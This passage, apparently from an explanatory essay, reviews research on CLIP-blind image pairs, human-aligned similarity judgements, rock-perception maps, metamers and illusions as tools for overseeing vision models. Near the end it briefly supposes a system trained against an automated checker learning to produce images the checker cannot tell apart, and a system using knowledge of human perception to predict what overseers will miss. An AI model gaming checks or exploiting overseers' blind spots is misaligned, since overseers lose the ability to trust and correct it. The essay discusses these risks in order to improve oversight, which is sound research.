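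These failures don't prove that the image encoder has discarded the details. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with three vision-language models that use the same image encoder with its weights unchanged. On the CLIP-blind pairs, CLIP scored 14%, while the three models scored 31%, 36% and 50%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained at least some of the details that CLIP missed.

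The difference was much larger on photographs of the same objects in different positions. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions in 1.9% of the left–right pairs, compared with 93% for LLaVA-1.5, one of the three models. CLIP chose the right caption for about 49% of the individual photographs, so it must have chosen the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. A program that used CLIP this way to check whether a robot had put a mug to the left of a plate would usually give the same answer whether the mug was on the left or the right.

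LLaVA-1.5 did better largely because it reads 576 of the encoder's outputs, each for a separate patch of the image, while CLIP compares a caption with a single summary of the image. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary, its left–right score was 9%, compared with 69% for a similarly trained version with the patches. Whether a checker can detect the difference therefore depends on which part of the network it reads. But even the best of the three models got half of the CLIP-blind pairs wrong.

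*Eyes Wide Shut?* added DINOv2's outputs to CLIP's, which raised an early LLaVA model's score on the CLIP-blind pairs from 5.5% to 16.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 24.7% to 28%. Later methods retrain CLIP with feedback from a large image generator. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* reports that these methods score higher than its own on one of the standard CLIP encoders.

Researchers still use the pairs, for example in *ESC* (2026), but there seem to be no published scores on them for the leading models of 2026. Other tests suggest that newer models see much better. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests other weaknesses of models that handle images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on its three task groups, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. These scores don't show whether the newer model's image encoder still merges pictures that people separate.

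### Agreement with human similarity judgements

The odd-one-out task instead compares networks with people on natural images. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat because they rely on background colour and texture.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks to agree with people on this task. The existing collection of human choices was large but covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a powerful network without damaging its other abilities. So they used the human choices to adjust the output of one network, the *teacher*, and left its weights unchanged. They then used the teacher to simulate human choices for a much larger set of images, and trained other networks, the *students*, on those.

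The researchers tested the student networks on new judgements from 473 people. The networks agreed with people more often and were more uncertain where people were slower to answer. For images from broadly different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This could help an overseer, because a system that is unsure about the cases people find hard is easier to supervise than one that is confidently wrong about them.

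The students usually learned categories better from one example, and they were more accurate when training and test images came from different subgroups of a category. They also gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Some of these gains may have come from learning from a strong teacher rather than from human-like similarities as such. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about as often as the better ordinary vision networks did, and less often than the students did.

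*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) examined which properties people and vision-language models use to judge how similar rocks are. The models rated the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs, 64,620 pairs in all. From each model's ratings, the researchers built an eight-dimensional map in which similar rocks lie close together. They then rotated and stretched each map to fit one based on human judgements.

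GPT-4o's map agreed closely with people's on lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but much less on red–green hue (0.32). When Sanders and colleagues gave its map ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings reflected hue even though the smaller map did not capture it. ResNet50, which only classifies images, agreed less with people on every dimension and hardly at all on hue.

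The researchers then used the maps to predict how people who were learning ten rock categories would sort 120 of the rocks. They assumed that the similarity of two rocks falls with their distance d on the map,

s = exp(−c · d)

where c sets how fast it falls, and that people tend to choose the category whose known examples are most similar in total. GPT-4o's map explained about 89% of the variation in people's choices, the map from human ratings 83.5%, and ResNet50's 55%.

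This doesn't mean that GPT-4o represents rocks in a more human way than people do. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers added five more properties that people had rated. GPT-4o's ratings are also answers to questions, not measurements of its activations, and the model may partly have learned what people would say, as it may have with questions about how an illusion looks. Sanders and colleagues caution that similar maps don't guarantee similar features or computations, and they tested only rocks.

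A network could do well on similarity judgements and badly on metamers, because they test different parts of a representation. Similarity judgements show whether the network puts natural images at the right distances from one another, while metamers show which images it puts in almost the same place, including images not found in any collection of photographs.

### Arguments for and against using metamers and illusions

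The best argument for metamers is that overseers often don't know what to look for. The search for CLIP-blind pairs needed a second network that could tell the photographs apart, and it could find only differences already present in the image collections. A metamer search needs neither a second network nor a collection that contains the difference, so it can reveal that a network represents different images as the same even when nobody suspected it. Illusion tests lack this advantage because they start from errors that people are already known to make.

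Metamers can also help locate where an error arises, which a model's answer to an illusion can't show on its own. In CLIP, images matched only to the summary should often swap left and right, while images matched to all the patches should usually preserve their order. An overseer could then make the checker read the patches. But metamers show only what a stage has discarded, not whether later stages use the rest, so the overseer would still have to test the checker itself.

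Feather and colleagues present metamers as a complement to existing benchmarks because metamer recognition was only loosely related to brain-prediction scores and robustness. But a new kind of failure matters for oversight only if it affects real use, and most late-stage metamers look like noise that no camera would produce.

CLIP-blind pairs partly answer this objection, because they are ordinary photographs that caused errors in working models. However, researchers selected them from huge collections because CLIP represented the two images in each pair as nearly the same, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The rarity of synthetic inputs among photographs offers little protection when a search or training process favors them. An attacker could look for images that an automated checker can't distinguish from acceptable ones, and a system trained to get high scores from the checker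 could come to produce such images without anyone intending it.

Another objection is that human illusions are mistakes, and a system that measures lengths should measure them correctly. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly note of their own method that human judgement has flaws and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable. Illusion tests can still be useful if nobody treats a human-like score as the goal. But as with the motion aftereffect, a system's accuracy usually matters more than whether it shares people's errors, so illusions are a weaker diagnostic than metamers.

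A more basic objection is that a system can see the world exactly as people do and still have different goals. It could use its knowledge of human perception to predict what an overseer will miss. Tests based on metamers and illusions can't detect either problem. The work on value learning supports only the limited reply that people can teach a system what they want more reliably when it groups cases as they do or knows how they group them. Shared representations may therefore help with misunderstandings, but they don't protect against a system that understands people and acts against them.

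No published study seems to have tested whether metamer or illusion scores predict how well people or automated monitors catch a model's errors. The learning and robustness benefits described above were linked to human-like similarity judgements, not to recognisable metamers. A good first test would compare LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet, which are about equally robust, although people recognise LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more easily. If people using the same tools predicted LowpassAlexNet's mistakes better than VOneAlexNet's, that would be the first direct evidence that the metamer test is useful for oversight.
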